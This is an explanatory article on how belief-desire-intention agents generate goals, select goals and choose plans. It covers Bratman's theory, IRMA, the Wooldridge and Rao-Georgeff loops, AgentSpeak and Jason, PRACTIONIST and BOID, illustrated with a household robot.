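# How belief-desire-intention agents generate goals, select goals and select plans

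## What does it mean for a BDI agent to deliberate?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that computes its behaviour from explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it has some motive to bring about and what it has committed itself to. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman and the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack outlined the design, basing it on a theory of human intention. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes the model as the basis of much of the research on symbolic agents, which reason over explicit statements.

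A BDI agent deliberates when it decides what to achieve. Deliberation is one half of practical reasoning, which ends in action, unlike theoretical reasoning, which ends in belief. The other half is means-ends reasoning, in which the agent decides how to achieve what it has chosen. For example, someone who decides to read a certain book today has deliberated, and then uses means-ends reasoning to decide whether to borrow it or buy it.

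Suppose a household robot is in the hall with its battery at 18 per cent, enough for a short errand but little more. Its owner calls from the bedroom for her medicine. The robot also has a standing wish to keep the living room tidy, and there are newspapers on the floor there.

The robot's beliefs are the information it holds about the world, such as the battery level, the newspapers and the medicine's place in the kitchen. Any of them may be wrong, since somebody may have moved the medicine. Its desires are the states of affairs it has some motive to bring about, here a charged battery, a delivered medicine and a tidy room, and these can conflict. A goal is a state or task the robot may adopt, such as fetching the medicine now. It remains a candidate goal until the robot selects it. An intention is a goal the robot has committed to, together with whatever plan it has adopted for that goal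 so far. The robot draws its plans from a plan library, a stock of recipes called plan-rules. Each plan-rule has a trigger (a new goal of fetching something), a condition on beliefs (the thing is in a room the robot can reach) and a body of steps (go there, grasp it, bring it back).

It is useful to distinguish desires from goals because the desire for a tidy room can last for years, while the goal of picking up these newspapers is temporary. Not everyone makes this distinction; de Silva and colleagues, for instance, treat goals and desires as the same thing.

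### Intentions and strong desires

It is less obvious why the robot needs intentions. It has desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them, so it seems it could just act on its strongest desire.

Many philosophers have held a desire-belief model of human intention, on which intending to go to the library is little more than having a suitably strong desire to go and a suitable belief about how to get there. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) is the best-known case against this model. It treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which in turn serve as inputs to further reasoning.

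Bratman's argument starts from what intentions do. Someone whose strongest desire is to go to the Tanner library at noon may still be seriously considering a concert instead. If they intended to go to the library, they would regard the matter as settled and stop thinking about the concert unless something new came up. Makowski (2016) points out in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* that Bratman first called this persistence inertia and later called it stability. Intentions also control conduct, so when noon comes the person normally goes. Finally, intentions pose problems for further reasoning. Someone who intends to take a bus to the library looks at the timetable and forms an intention to take a particular bus.

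Intentions must also be consistent with one another in a way that desires need not be. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both. Bratman (1984) argued in *Two Faces of Intention* that it is irrational to intend both while knowing this. He calls the requirement strong consistency, meaning that it should be possible to carry out all of one's intentions together in a world where one's beliefs are true. He adds that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that they find equally attractive, in which case their desires and beliefs did not determine which one they chose.

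*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives an example in which these roles work together. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out before weighing its merits. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, which are a cab and a bus after the meeting.

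Sinhababu (2013) argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* that an intention is a desire that meets certain conditions, rather than a separate state of mind. The person must believe that a situation will arise in which some behaviour would make the desired outcome more likely, and must be disposed to start that behaviour on recognising the situation, without further practical reasoning. Desires motivate, so they can control conduct. They also direct attention to whatever would satisfy them, which explains why people look for means to carry out their intentions. Beliefs rule out rival plans, since a person who believes she will be at the library at noon will not plan to be elsewhere then. The persistence of intentions hardly needs a special explanation on this view, because people also seldom reconsider their beliefs without cause.

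This is a serious reply, and Bratman himself described his 1984 argument as indirect. He showed what a theory that treats intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires could look like, and took its plausibility as evidence against the alternative. The dispute matters little, however, to someone designing a program. Sinhababu grants that engineers could build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, considers the question of reduction of "little or no importance" for AI, because intentions can have a special role in the architecture whatever they consist of.

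Sinhababu describes a woman who switches between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar, because her desires for them are almost equally strong and small fluctuations change which is stronger. A household robot that recomputed its strongest desire every second might likewise keep turning in the hall between the charger and the kitchen as its battery reading fluctuated.

### Limited time to think

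An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out at each instant which available action has the highest expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Real agents need time for this calculation. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that changes in the world will undermine the assumptions it is using. They found that neither decision theory nor AI planning had dealt with this problem. Decision theory took the list of alternatives as given, which presupposes that somebody has already done the means-ends reasoning. AI planning systems had typically built a plan first and executed it afterwards, on the assumption that the world would not change in between.

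Deciding in advance eases the problem. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting can spend its time on how to get there and ignore options that would make it late. Advance decisions also help the agent coordinate its activities with one another and with other people, such as someone waiting at the airport.

None of this works if the agent keeps reopening its decisions. Reconsidering takes time, and because plans become entangled, dropping one can mean reworking several others. Bratman therefore concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have abandoned after reconsidering it. For example, suppose someone on the way to the theatre learns that a string quartet is playing the same evening. On reflection they might prefer the quartet, but by too little to justify the time spent reflecting.

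People cannot work out each time whether reconsidering would be worth it, because working that out takes more deliberation. Bratman argues that they rely on habits instead, and that such a habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of their rational desires is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) raises a dilemma for this view. If the value of the general practice gives people a reason for each act that falls under it, then merely deciding on something, however foolishly, creates a reason to do it. If it does not, people have reason to maintain a pattern of thinking that is irrational in the particular case. Bratman has since added other defences, including one based on the value of governing oneself over time.

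The designer of a robot has an easier task, because she chooses one policy for many occasions and can judge it by how well the robot does overall. Bratman conjectured that an unrestricted version of this two-level reasoning might suit AI architectures better than it suits a theory of human rationality.

### IRMA

The architecture that Bratman, Israel and Pollack built on these ideas later became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It is a high-level specification that leaves several components for others to work out. It has four stores of information: beliefs, desires, a plan library, and intentions structured into plans. Bratman and colleagues use the word "plan" only for what the agent has adopted. They regard the recipes in the library as something like beliefs about which actions have which effects under which conditions.

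Adopted plans are usually partial. A plan may leave stretches of time empty, or it may specify an end but not the means, as when an agent has decided to buy a book but not how to pay. How much a plan specifies affects which other plans it conflicts with. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the payment method open.

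Options for new intentions come from two components. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in an unfinished plan. It can do so at any time, but must do so before the plan fails for lack of a next step. The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to perceived changes in the environment, and these need not serve any existing intention. A compatibility filter then checks both kinds of option against the agent's current plans. Compatible options go to a deliberation process, which weighs competing options and produces new intentions.

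The filter must take little computation to run, or it saves nothing. The paper suggests checking only for overlaps in time and place with actions the agent already intends. For an important class of cases, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of intervals. The paper also suggests tolerating a filter that makes mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the agent's intentions, or "clogged" and block some that don't.

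Agents plan with incomplete information, so a filter that always excluded incompatible options would be harmful. IRMA therefore runs a filter override in parallel with the compatibility filter. The override encodes the conditions under which an incompatible option still deserves attention. If an incompatible option meets none of these conditions, the agent does not consider it further. If it meets one, the agent reconsiders the intention it conflicts with, and the deliberation process chooses between the two, and may well keep the old intention.

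Suppose the household robot has set out for the medicine. The filter removes the option of picking up the newspapers, because that would need the same gripper at the same time. With the battery at 18 per cent, it also removes the option of charging now, because that would interrupt the errand. But the designer has included an override condition for a battery below 8 per cent, so if the charge drops to 7 per cent, the robot stops to weigh charging against fetching the medicine.

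Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and bold when it does not. They illustrate both with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a terminal's faulty display and brings a new picture tube because it expects the old one to be burnt out.

| What Rosie finds on arrival | Override | Result | Did it pay? |
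|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Triggers | Rosie turns it up, a far cheaper repair | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better than replacement | Triggers | Rosie repairs it, after a complicated comparison | No, the comparison cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Triggers | Rosie replaces it as planned | No, the comparison changed nothing |
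| A spare tube of another kind, worse than the one Rosie brought | Does not trigger | Rosie carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Does not trigger | Rosie carries on | No, a quick check would have been worth it |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | Does not trigger | Rosie carries on | Yes |

In the sixth case, Rosie uses the inferior tube, although deliberation would have favoured the other. Her design is not at fault, because the combined effort of comparing the tubes and switching would have outweighed the benefit.

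No override can get every case right. One that triggered exactly when a change of plan was worthwhile would already have done the deliberating, and the agent could adopt whatever option triggered it. Cariani infers that the override must take less effort than deliberation and predict its outcome imperfectly. The designer therefore has to balance needless reconsideration against missed chances to improve the plan. If picture tubes are expensive, it may be sensible for Rosie to reconsider whenever an alternative to replacement turns up, even if some of that thought is wasted. If two tubes barely differ, Rosie should usually ignore the spare. The 1988 paper does not specify what the override conditions should contain. Cariani proposes reopening an intention when an incompatible prospect is valuable enough on some single dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Other researchers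 have run experiments on how firmly an agent should hold to its commitments.

### Three choices

IRMA's deliberation process weighs any competing options that survive the filter, including rival means to a single end, such as the library and the bookshop. De Silva and colleagues use "deliberation" more narrowly, to mean deciding what to achieve but not how. In that sense, deliberation involves two choices, goal generation and goal selection, and means-ends reasoning adds a third, plan selection.

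Goal generation determines which goals the agent considers. The household robot has three candidate goals: fetching the medicine, because its owner asked for it; charging, because its battery is low; and tidying the living room, because the newspapers turn its standing wish for a tidy room into a goal. If the room had already been tidy, the robot would still have had the wish, but the wish would not have produced a goal.

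In goal selection, the agent decides which candidate goals become intentions. The robot might commit to the medicine and then to charging, and leave the newspapers for another day.

In plan selection, the robot decides how to pursue a goal it has adopted. It could reach the kitchen straight down the hall or by a longer route through the dining room. It can commit to the errand before choosing a route, because an intention can rest on a partial plan. If the hall turns out to be blocked, the robot has to choose another route, but it need not reconsider whether to fetch the medicine unless the longer route would use up its battery.

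## Where do the three choices sit in a BDI program?

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) judged IRMA too abstract to be a useful practical system. A running program needs a deliberation cycle, a loop from perception to action with a procedure for every step. Goal generation, goal selection and plan selection must all happen in that loop, but they need not each have their own procedure. Two well-known loops put them in different places.

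### Wooldridge's loop

Michael Wooldridge published a generic BDI loop in 1999, and *Towards More Flexible BDI Agents* (Saadi, Maamri and Sahnoun, 2012) is one of the papers that build on it. The agent keeps sets of beliefs B, desires D and intentions I. Each pass through the loop runs four lines.

The first is B := brf(B, p), where p is the latest percept and brf is the belief revision function. The household robot uses it to add its owner's call and the battery reading to its beliefs.

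The next line, D := options(B, I), uses the agent's beliefs and current intentions to work out what the agent might now try to achieve. For the robot, the options are the medicine, the charger and the newspapers. Options have to be consistent with what the agent already intends, so this line does some of the checking that the compatibility filter does in IRMA.

The agent deliberates in the third line, I := filter(B, D, I). It drops any intention that it can no longer achieve or that would cost more than it is worth, keeps the others and adopts new ones. Wooldridge imposes one restriction on this function:

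filter(B, D, I) ⊆ I ∪ D

The filter can only select from existing intentions and current options, so if the options function leaves out picking up the newspapers, the robot cannot decide to do it. Goal generation and goal selection are therefore separate steps in this loop.

The last line, execute(I), returns an intention that the robot can carry out directly as an action, such as driving forward.

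The options function and the filter choose the goal on one pass and the means on later passes, so none of the four lines is reserved for choosing a plan. Wooldridge also assigns means-ends reasoning to the options function. Once the robot intends to deliver the medicine, the next call to that function returns more concrete options, such as driving down the hall or going through the dining room, and the filter adopts one of them. This continues until the robot has an intention that corresponds to a single action.

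Wooldridge's later textbook, *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, gives each half of practical reasoning its own line in the agent's loop. The agent deliberates about which intention to achieve next, uses means-ends reasoning to get a plan for it, and executes the plan. In this first version of the loop, the robot would not observe the world again until the plan had ended.

### Rao and Georgeff's loop

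The second loop comes from engineers who already had a working system. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described a mobile robot that had explicit beliefs, desires and intentions and could reason about them. Its control system was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first implementations of the BDI model. PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of plans and an "intention structure", which holds the plans the system has chosen to execute. d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues (1998), in *A Formal Specification of dMARS*, called PRS the best established agent architecture then available.

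Rao and Georgeff's loop has seven steps, which the agent repeats indefinitely:

1. The option generator reads a queue of events and returns a list of options.
2. A procedure named "deliberate" selects some of these options.
3. The agent adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. If an intention has an action ready, the agent performs it.
5. Events that have happened outside the agent in the meantime join the queue.
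6. The agent drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled.
7. It also drops those that it can no longer fulfil.

Rao and Georgeff describe the abstract version of this loop as an idealisation. It does not specify how to generate options or deliberate over them fast enough. It also assumes that the agent holds all the logical consequences of its beliefs, desires and intentions, and no program can compute the proofs this would require.

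Their practical version, a simplified form of PRS and its successor dMARS, keeps the loop but restricts what goes into it. Beliefs are plain facts about the current state of the world, without "or" or "if". Options are plans from the library whose trigger matches an event and whose condition holds. An intention is a stack of plans, in which the plan for a subgoal sits on top of the plan that called for it.

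Suppose the robot's queue contains the owner's request and the low battery reading. The option generator might return three plans: deliver the medicine through the hall, deliver it through the dining room, or drive to the charger and plug in. If the agent selects the first, it accepts the errand and chooses the route in one decision.

The word "options" therefore means desires in Wooldridge's loop and plans in Rao and Georgeff's practical one. When deliberating, Wooldridge's robot can weigh the medicine against the newspapers without having a plan for either, whereas Rao and Georgeff's robot compares ready-made plans, some of which may serve the same goal.

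### One cycle of an AgentSpeak program

Rao published AgentSpeak in 1996 as an abstract programming language that reduces PRS to its essentials. Jason is a widely used interpreter for an extended version of it. The household robot's program might contain these three plan-rules:

```
1.  +!deliver(X) : in(X, kitchen) & clear(hall)
       <- go_down(hall); grasp(X); !hand_over(X).

2.  +!deliver(X) : in(X, kitchen) & clear(dining_room)
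       <- go_through(dining_room); grasp(X); !hand_over(X).

3.  +battery(B) : B < 20
       <- go_to(charger); plug_in.
```

The trigger comes before the colon, where "+!" marks a new goal and a plain "+" marks a new belief. The condition on beliefs comes between the colon and the arrow, and the steps come after the arrow. A step that starts with "!" is a subgoal, and the robot will need another plan for it.

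In AgentSpeak, the programmer can define three functions, which select an event, a plan for that event, and an intention to advance. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) sets out a full reasoning cycle with these functions, and the following trace uses its main steps.

When the cycle begins, two events are waiting. The owner's call has produced a new goal, deliver(medicine), and the gauge has produced a new belief, battery(18). The robot also believes that the medicine is in the kitchen and that both routes are clear.

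**Event.** The programmer wrote the event function to put the owner's requests first, so it picks the new goal and leaves the battery event in the queue.

**Plan.** The interpreter finds two relevant rules, 1 and 2, whose triggers match the event. It then checks which are applicable, meaning that the robot believes their conditions. Both are, so the plan function has to choose one. In many BDI languages, according to de Silva and colleagues, this choice is arbitrary or follows the order of the rules in the program. Here the function chooses rule 1, and the interpreter creates an intention containing that plan.

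**Intention.** The robot has only one intention, so the intention function picks it. The robot performs the first step, driving down the hall to the kitchen.

In the next cycle, the robot handles the battery event. Rule 3 is applicable and gives it a second intention, so the intention function now has two to choose between. One basic method is round robin, in which intentions take turns advancing by one step. The robot would then leave the kitchen for the charger without the medicine, and on the next turn try to grasp the medicine while at the charger. More careful methods of interleaving plans exist, but the programmer has to supply one or choose a platform that has one.

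The robot never decided whether to accept either goal. The event function selected which event to handle first, and each event led to an intention because an applicable rule existed for it. In the standard cycle in de Silva and colleagues' survey, the agent updates its events and beliefs, selects plans and executes a step of an intention, but it also never decides whether to adopt a goal. They note that most BDI languages don't support deliberating about this.

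A programmer can still make the robot ignore its battery during an errand, for example by adding to rule 3 the condition that no delivery is in progress. But this puts a decision about goals inside the condition of a plan-rule, where it is hard to find and someone adding another errand could easily forget it. The robot does nothing about the newspapers. It may believe that they are on the floor, but no rule has a matching trigger, and the standing wish for a tidy room is not in the program.

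### Procedural and declarative goals

The goal deliver(medicine) in this program is procedural, meaning a goal to do something. A declarative goal, such as has(owner, medicine), is a goal for something to be true. The difference matters when something other than the robot changes the world.

Suppose a neighbour brings the owner her medicine while the robot is still in the hall. A robot with the declarative goal drops that goal as soon as it learns this, because an agent should not pursue a state that it believes already holds. A robot with the procedural goal carries on to the kitchen unless the programmer has written something to stop it. If the robot instead completes every step but the owner never receives the bottle, the procedural goal counts as finished because its plan has ended, but the declarative goal remains because the state it describes does not hold.

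A declarative goal can also require several conditions to hold at the same time. In an example from De Silva and colleagues, the goal that block 1 is on block 2 and block 2 is on block 3 requires both to be true in the same state. If these were two separate goals, an agent could achieve one after the other without both ever being true at once.

Most languages support one type or the other. PRS, JACK, Jason, Jadex and the original version of 3APL use procedural goals, while GOAL, 2APL and later versions of 3APL use declarative ones. However, Morreale, Bonura and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, count Jadex as declarative because it represents goals explicitly and manages their life cycle. De Silva and colleagues instead classify goals by whether they describe a state that the agent can compare with its beliefs. Programmers can also imitate declarative goals in a procedural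 language, for example in Jason with a pattern of plan-rules that adds conditions for success and failure.

A language with declarative goals need not include a step for selecting goals. In both kinds of language, an agent that has a goal normally counts as having adopted it. An agent could use the description in a declarative goal to recognise a conflict or an impossible task, but its cycle still needs a step that checks for them.

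### When committing to a goal means starting a plan

Morreale and colleagues argue that many BDI platforms have diverged from the theory. Desires are types of event in AgentSpeak and procedures in the original 3APL, and in such systems intentions are plans being executed. Being committed to a goal is then the same as executing a plan for it, so deliberation and means-ends reasoning merge. The agent has no record of its goal apart from the plan it is running, so it cannot tell whether the goal is impossible, already achieved or incompatible with another goal.

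Their alternative is PRACTIONIST, a framework in which every goal has a success condition and a possibility condition. The programmer also declares relations between goals. For example, two goals may be inconsistent, one may be preferable to the other, or achieving one may automatically achieve the other.

When a PRACTIONIST agent desires a goal, it first checks whether it believes the goal is possible and whether the goal conflicts with those it is already pursuing. If the goals conflict, the agent drops the old ones and adopts the new one only if it prefers the new one. If it doesn't, the new goal remains a desire. Before looking for a plan, the agent checks whether the goal is already achieved or whether one of its active goals will achieve it anyway. For the household robot, the programmer could declare charging inconsistent with delivering and give the delivery preference. The low battery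 would then make the robot desire to charge, but it would not go to the charger while the delivery was under way.

This agent can commit itself to a goal for which it has no working plan, because the possibility condition concerns the goal and not the plan library. Saadi and colleagues avoid this by using information about plans when choosing goals. In their architecture, a new goal must wait until the agent has an applicable plan for it before the filter can consider it. The new goal conflicts with one that the agent is already executing only if every applicable plan for the new goal clashes with the plan in progress. The robot could thus accept a second errand if even one route left the first undisturbed. The agent still decides separately whether to adopt a goal, but it checks the available plans first.

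Rao and Georgeff chose a merged design because they wanted agents that could act in time. An agent that had to prove theorems about its beliefs, desires and intentions might take arbitrarily long to act, whereas matching an event against stored plans is quick. They developed these methods for demanding applications such as OASIS, an air-traffic management system that ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once and was undergoing trials at Sydney airport on live radar data.

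The OASIS designers also made some of the choices themselves. An aircraft can usually meet its arrival time in many ways, including flying low at full speed. The aircraft agents' plans contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the agents never had to consider the others.

The other reason is modularity. Each plan includes the conditions under which it applies, so programmers can add one without rewriting the rest. They can start with plans for the essential situations and write more specific ones as they find faults. Rao and Georgeff report that in an air-combat simulator, replacing FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with plans cut the time to change tactics from two months to less than a day.

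These are good reasons to use stored plans, but weaker reasons to leave out goal selection. The simulator's developers compared plans with FORTRAN, and PRACTIONIST also stores its plans in a library. The argument from speed rules out open-ended proof inside the loop. Looking up whether two goals conflict can be a much smaller task, at least when the programmer has declared the conflicts in advance. However, someone has to write down how the goals relate to one another and keep the list up to date.

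A programmer can still add a decision about goals to a merged design. In JACK, for example, when several plans apply to one goal, the agent can take on a special goal of choosing between them, which it handles with a separate plan. Leask and Logan observe in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL* that BDI languages typically come with a single built-in deliberation strategy. Their language lets programmers write the strategy as part of the agent program.

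### Reactive rules inside goal plans

Rule 3 of the robot's program has another defect, which Bordini and colleagues set out to correct. The rule responds to a change of belief, so the resulting intention has no explicit goal. The programmer knows that the robot goes to the charger to keep its battery above some level, but the robot has no record of this purpose. Such rules are also hard to reuse. If thirst triggers a plan for making tea, the agent needs another plan to make tea for a guest, even though the recipe is the same.

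Their proposal, which extends the 2018 language AgentSpeak(ER), is that only goals should trigger plans. Reactions to belief changes go inside the plan for the goal they serve. Each plan may also have a goal condition, which defines success. On every cycle, the agent drops any goal whose condition it believes to be true, along with the plans stacked on top of it. This brings part of the declarative view into a procedural language.

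The programmer could now put a battery rule inside the delivery plan. If the charge falls too low on the way, the agent places the charging steps ahead of the remaining delivery steps in the same intention. Because the rule belongs to the delivery, the programmer can end the rule with a drive back to the kitchen. However, the agent passes each change of belief to all its intentions, so two deliveries that both contain the rule would each add a trip to the charger.

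Bordini and colleagues implemented the idea in two platforms, Jason and ASTRA. They tested it with a bidding protocol in which one agent announces a task, eleven others bid or decline, and the first agent awards the contract. They ran increasing numbers of these protocols at once. Running time in Jason grew linearly with the number of protocols, and the new version was faster than the old one on both platforms.

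The ordinary Jason program lost time because its rules for incoming bids were relevant even while the agent was still announcing the task, so the interpreter kept considering them needlessly. Two of its rules could also trigger the award of the same contract, so the programmers had added a condition to check that the agent did not already intend to award it. Here too, they were using a plan-rule's condition to select goals, and the check took longer the more intentions the agent had.

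Bordini and colleagues caution that the gain may be specific to this application. The ASTRA comparison is better controlled, because its two programs were almost identical apart from the nesting. Neither test measured whether the agents made better choices.

The proposal gives every intention an explicit goal but leaves the decision to adopt a goal largely unchanged. When another agent sends a request, the interpreter checks that there is an applicable plan and that the goal is not already achieved. If both conditions hold, the goal becomes an intention, whatever else the agent is doing.

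The systems place the three choices as follows:

| System | Goal generation | Goal selection | Plan selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge's generic loop | Options function | Filter | Options function and filter, on later passes |
| Wooldridge's textbook loop | No line of its own | Deliberation line | Means-ends line |
| PRS and dMARS, in Rao and Georgeff's practical loop | Events, and subgoals in plans | No separate step; a goal becomes an intention when the agent selects a plan for it | Option generator lists applicable plans; "deliberate" selects among them |
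| AgentSpeak and Jason | Initial goals, requests from other agents, and subgoals in plans | No separate step; the event function sets the order | Plan function |
| Jason and ASTRA with nested rules | As in AgentSpeak | Only a check that the goal is not already achieved | Plan function, which also considers rules inside current plans |
| PRACTIONIST | Desires that arise while the agent executes plans | Checks on possibility, conflict and preference | Choice of an applicable plan, after the agent has adopted the goal |
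| Saadi and colleagues' architecture | Goal generator, from motives, beliefs and active goals | Filter, for goals that already have an applicable plan | Preference for applicable plans that do not clash with those in progress |

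## How does an agent generate candidate goals?

Nothing in the household robot's AgentSpeak program could turn its standing wish for a tidy living room into a goal. BDI theory has a similar gap. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (2002), Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg observed that formal models usually contain either desires or goals but not both, so they cannot describe how desires become goals. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 report on the BDI model immediately translates desires into goals. Wooldridge's 2000 book on rational agents first allows desires to conflict, but the logic it then develops makes conflict impossible, so its desires are closer to goals.

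### From desires to goals

Dignum and colleagues distinguish desires from goals by feasibility and consistency. A person may desire something impossible, or several things that exclude one another, but an agent's goals should be achievable, both individually and together. In logical notation, the consistency requirement is G(φ) → ¬G(¬φ), meaning that an agent with the goal φ does not also have the goal not-φ.

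Few laws of this kind hold for desires. Someone who wants to spend time with their family and wants to finish a paper probably does not want to do both at once. Desires and intentions can also differ. People can intend to finish a paper at the weekend while desiring not to work then, and they can desire to insult their boss without intending to do it.

An agent needs a procedure for turning desires into goals. Dignum and colleagues propose one that also uses obligations and norms. In their terms, an obligation is something the agent owes to a particular party, often because of an agreement, and breaking it usually carries a penalty. A norm is more stable and belongs to a whole group. The procedure weighs desires, obligations and norms against the agent's beliefs and returns a consistent set of goals. A second procedure then forms intentions from those goals.

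In their example, a program has to buy a book for its owner as cheaply as possible. Through bad timing, it ends up committed to paying Amazon $40, an eBay seller $35 and a broker called El Cheapo $28. The owner needs one copy and can spend at most $50. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, backing out at eBay damages the owner's public reputation, and backing out at El Cheapo does little harm. The desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo, at $38 including Amazon's cancellation fee. The penalties for breaking obligations favour Amazon. A norm that public commitments come first favours eBay.

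Desires, obligations and norms each rank the possible outcomes, so the program has to merge three rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more possible outcomes, no method of merging rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Two of these conditions are that the merged ranking should keep any preference that no individual ranking contradicts, and that no single ranking should always determine the result.

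Dignum and colleagues consider giving up the second of these conditions. An agent that always puts obligations first is then dutiful, one that puts norms first is social, and one that puts desires first is hedonistic. The agent could instead score obligations, norms and desires on a common scale, but the weights would stay fixed while circumstances changed. An extra $10, for example, matters less to someone whose income has grown.

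They also suggest a majority rule, where the agent adopts whatever at least two of the three sources prefer. This is sensible for a choice between two alternatives, but the book-buying program has three, and each source prefers a different one. In the story, the program avoids the choice. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee, discovers that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, cancels that bid and orders from El Cheapo.

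### BOID

The BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) architecture resolves such conflicts with a fixed order of priority. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed it for an agent with too much input, whose main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to follow.

The architecture has a component for each of the four attitudes, and each component contains conditional rules of the form a → b. When a holds, a belief rule means that the agent expects b, an obligation rule means that it ought to bring about b, and a desire rule means that it wants b. Intention rules record what the agent decided in earlier rounds. All the rules are default rules, which the agent applies unless it has already derived the opposite conclusion.

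Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, give a procedure for deriving goals from these rules. The agent starts with a set E that contains its observations, which no rule can override. A rule a → b is applicable to E if a follows from E and neither b nor its negation does. A priority function ρ assigns a number to every rule. If all the numbers differ, the procedure is as follows:

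1. Find all the rules that are applicable to E.
2. Take the one with the highest priority and add its conclusion to E.
3. Repeat until no rule is applicable.

The final set is an extension. (The 2001 paper numbers the rules the other way round, so the lowest number goes first.)

In their example, an agent intends to go to a conference in Washington. It has an obligation to take a cheap room and a desire to stay near the conference site, but it believes that no room there is both cheap and near. A social agent could have these rules and priorities:

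```
5  belief       go & cheap_room  ->  not near_site
4  belief       go & near_site   ->  not cheap_room
3  intention    (always)         ->  go
2  obligation   go               ->  cheap_room
1  desire       go               ->  near_site
```

Suppose the agent has observed nothing relevant, so E is empty. Only the intention is applicable, because every other rule requires "go", so the agent adds "go" to E. The obligation and the desire are now applicable. The obligation has the higher priority, so the agent adds "cheap_room". This makes the belief about cheap rooms applicable, and the agent adds "not near_site". The desire is no longer applicable, because E contains the negation of its conclusion. The procedure stops with the extension {go, cheap_room, not near_site}.

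To make the agent selfish, the designer swaps the last two priorities, giving the desire 2 and the obligation 1. After adding "go", the agent now adds "near_site". The belief about nearby rooms gives "not cheap_room", which blocks the obligation. The extension is {go, near_site, not cheap_room}, and the agent takes an expensive room close to the conference. (The list of priorities printed in the paper ranks the desire above the obligation even for the social agent. This must be a slip, because the paper then applies the obligation first.)

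Whenever the agent adds a conclusion from another component, it goes back to its belief rules, so it can work out some of the consequences of a goal before committing to it. In this example, the social agent discovers this way that a cheap room means a long walk.

The procedure generates goals and selects among them in a single pass, so a nearby room never becomes a candidate goal for the social agent, and a later selection step would have only one extension to choose from. The extension also mixes goals with predictions. The agent expects to stay far from the site but isn't trying to, and the extension doesn't distinguish this prediction from the agent's goals.

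### Agent types

When the components are ranked so that every rule of one has priority over every rule of the next, their order defines a type of agent. BOID's four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Work on BOID concentrates on the six orders that put beliefs first, and agents with these orders are called realistic. An agent that put desires before beliefs could conclude that it will take a long holiday while believing that it cannot get the time off work.

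Dastani and van der Torre define three further types of realistic agent. In a stable agent, intentions come before desires. In a social agent, obligations come before desires, and in a selfish agent, desires come before obligations.

| Order, highest priority first | Stable? | Social or selfish? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires | Yes | Social |
| Beliefs, obligations, desires, intentions | No | Social |
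| Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Yes | Social |
| Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations | Yes | Selfish |
| Beliefs, desires, intentions, obligations | No | Selfish |
| Beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions | No | Selfish |

The 2001 paper used "stable" more strictly, for agents whose intentions come before both desires and obligations. Suppose an agent plans to go to a conference, then learns that it ought to visit its mother-in-law the same weekend. It goes to the conference if its intentions come before its obligations, and visits its mother-in-law if its obligations come first. The 2002 definition may still count an agent that makes the visit as stable.

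Agent types are useful when a designer cannot foresee the situations an agent will face and can only specify its general tendencies, but they are crude. The household robot should probably put its owner's request before its desire to charge when the battery is at 18 per cent, but not when it is at 3 per cent. Neither a social nor a selfish order allows for this. Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing a component into subcomponents, so that some desires come before some obligations and others come after them. A designer who keeps dividing components will end up ranking individual rules.

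### When there are several extensions

A designer may not want to rank every pair of rules. If several applicable rules share the highest priority, the agent applies each one to a separate copy of E and continues with all the copies.

For example, an agent believes it is in a non-smoking area. It intends to smoke, but also intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas. If the second intention has higher priority, there is only one extension, and the agent does not smoke in it. If the two intentions have equal priority, there are two extensions, and the agent smokes in one of them.

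When two conflicting rules have equal priority, the tie doubles the number of extensions, so ten independent ties produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions. Ties between compatible rules also add computation, because the agent explores different orders of applying them. Ten compatible rules of equal priority lead to a single extension, but after five steps the procedure holds 252 partial sets, one for each choice of five rules from ten. Dastani and van der Torre note that in practice an agent computes only the extensions it can reach before its resources run out. The goals it considers may therefore depend on how much time it had.

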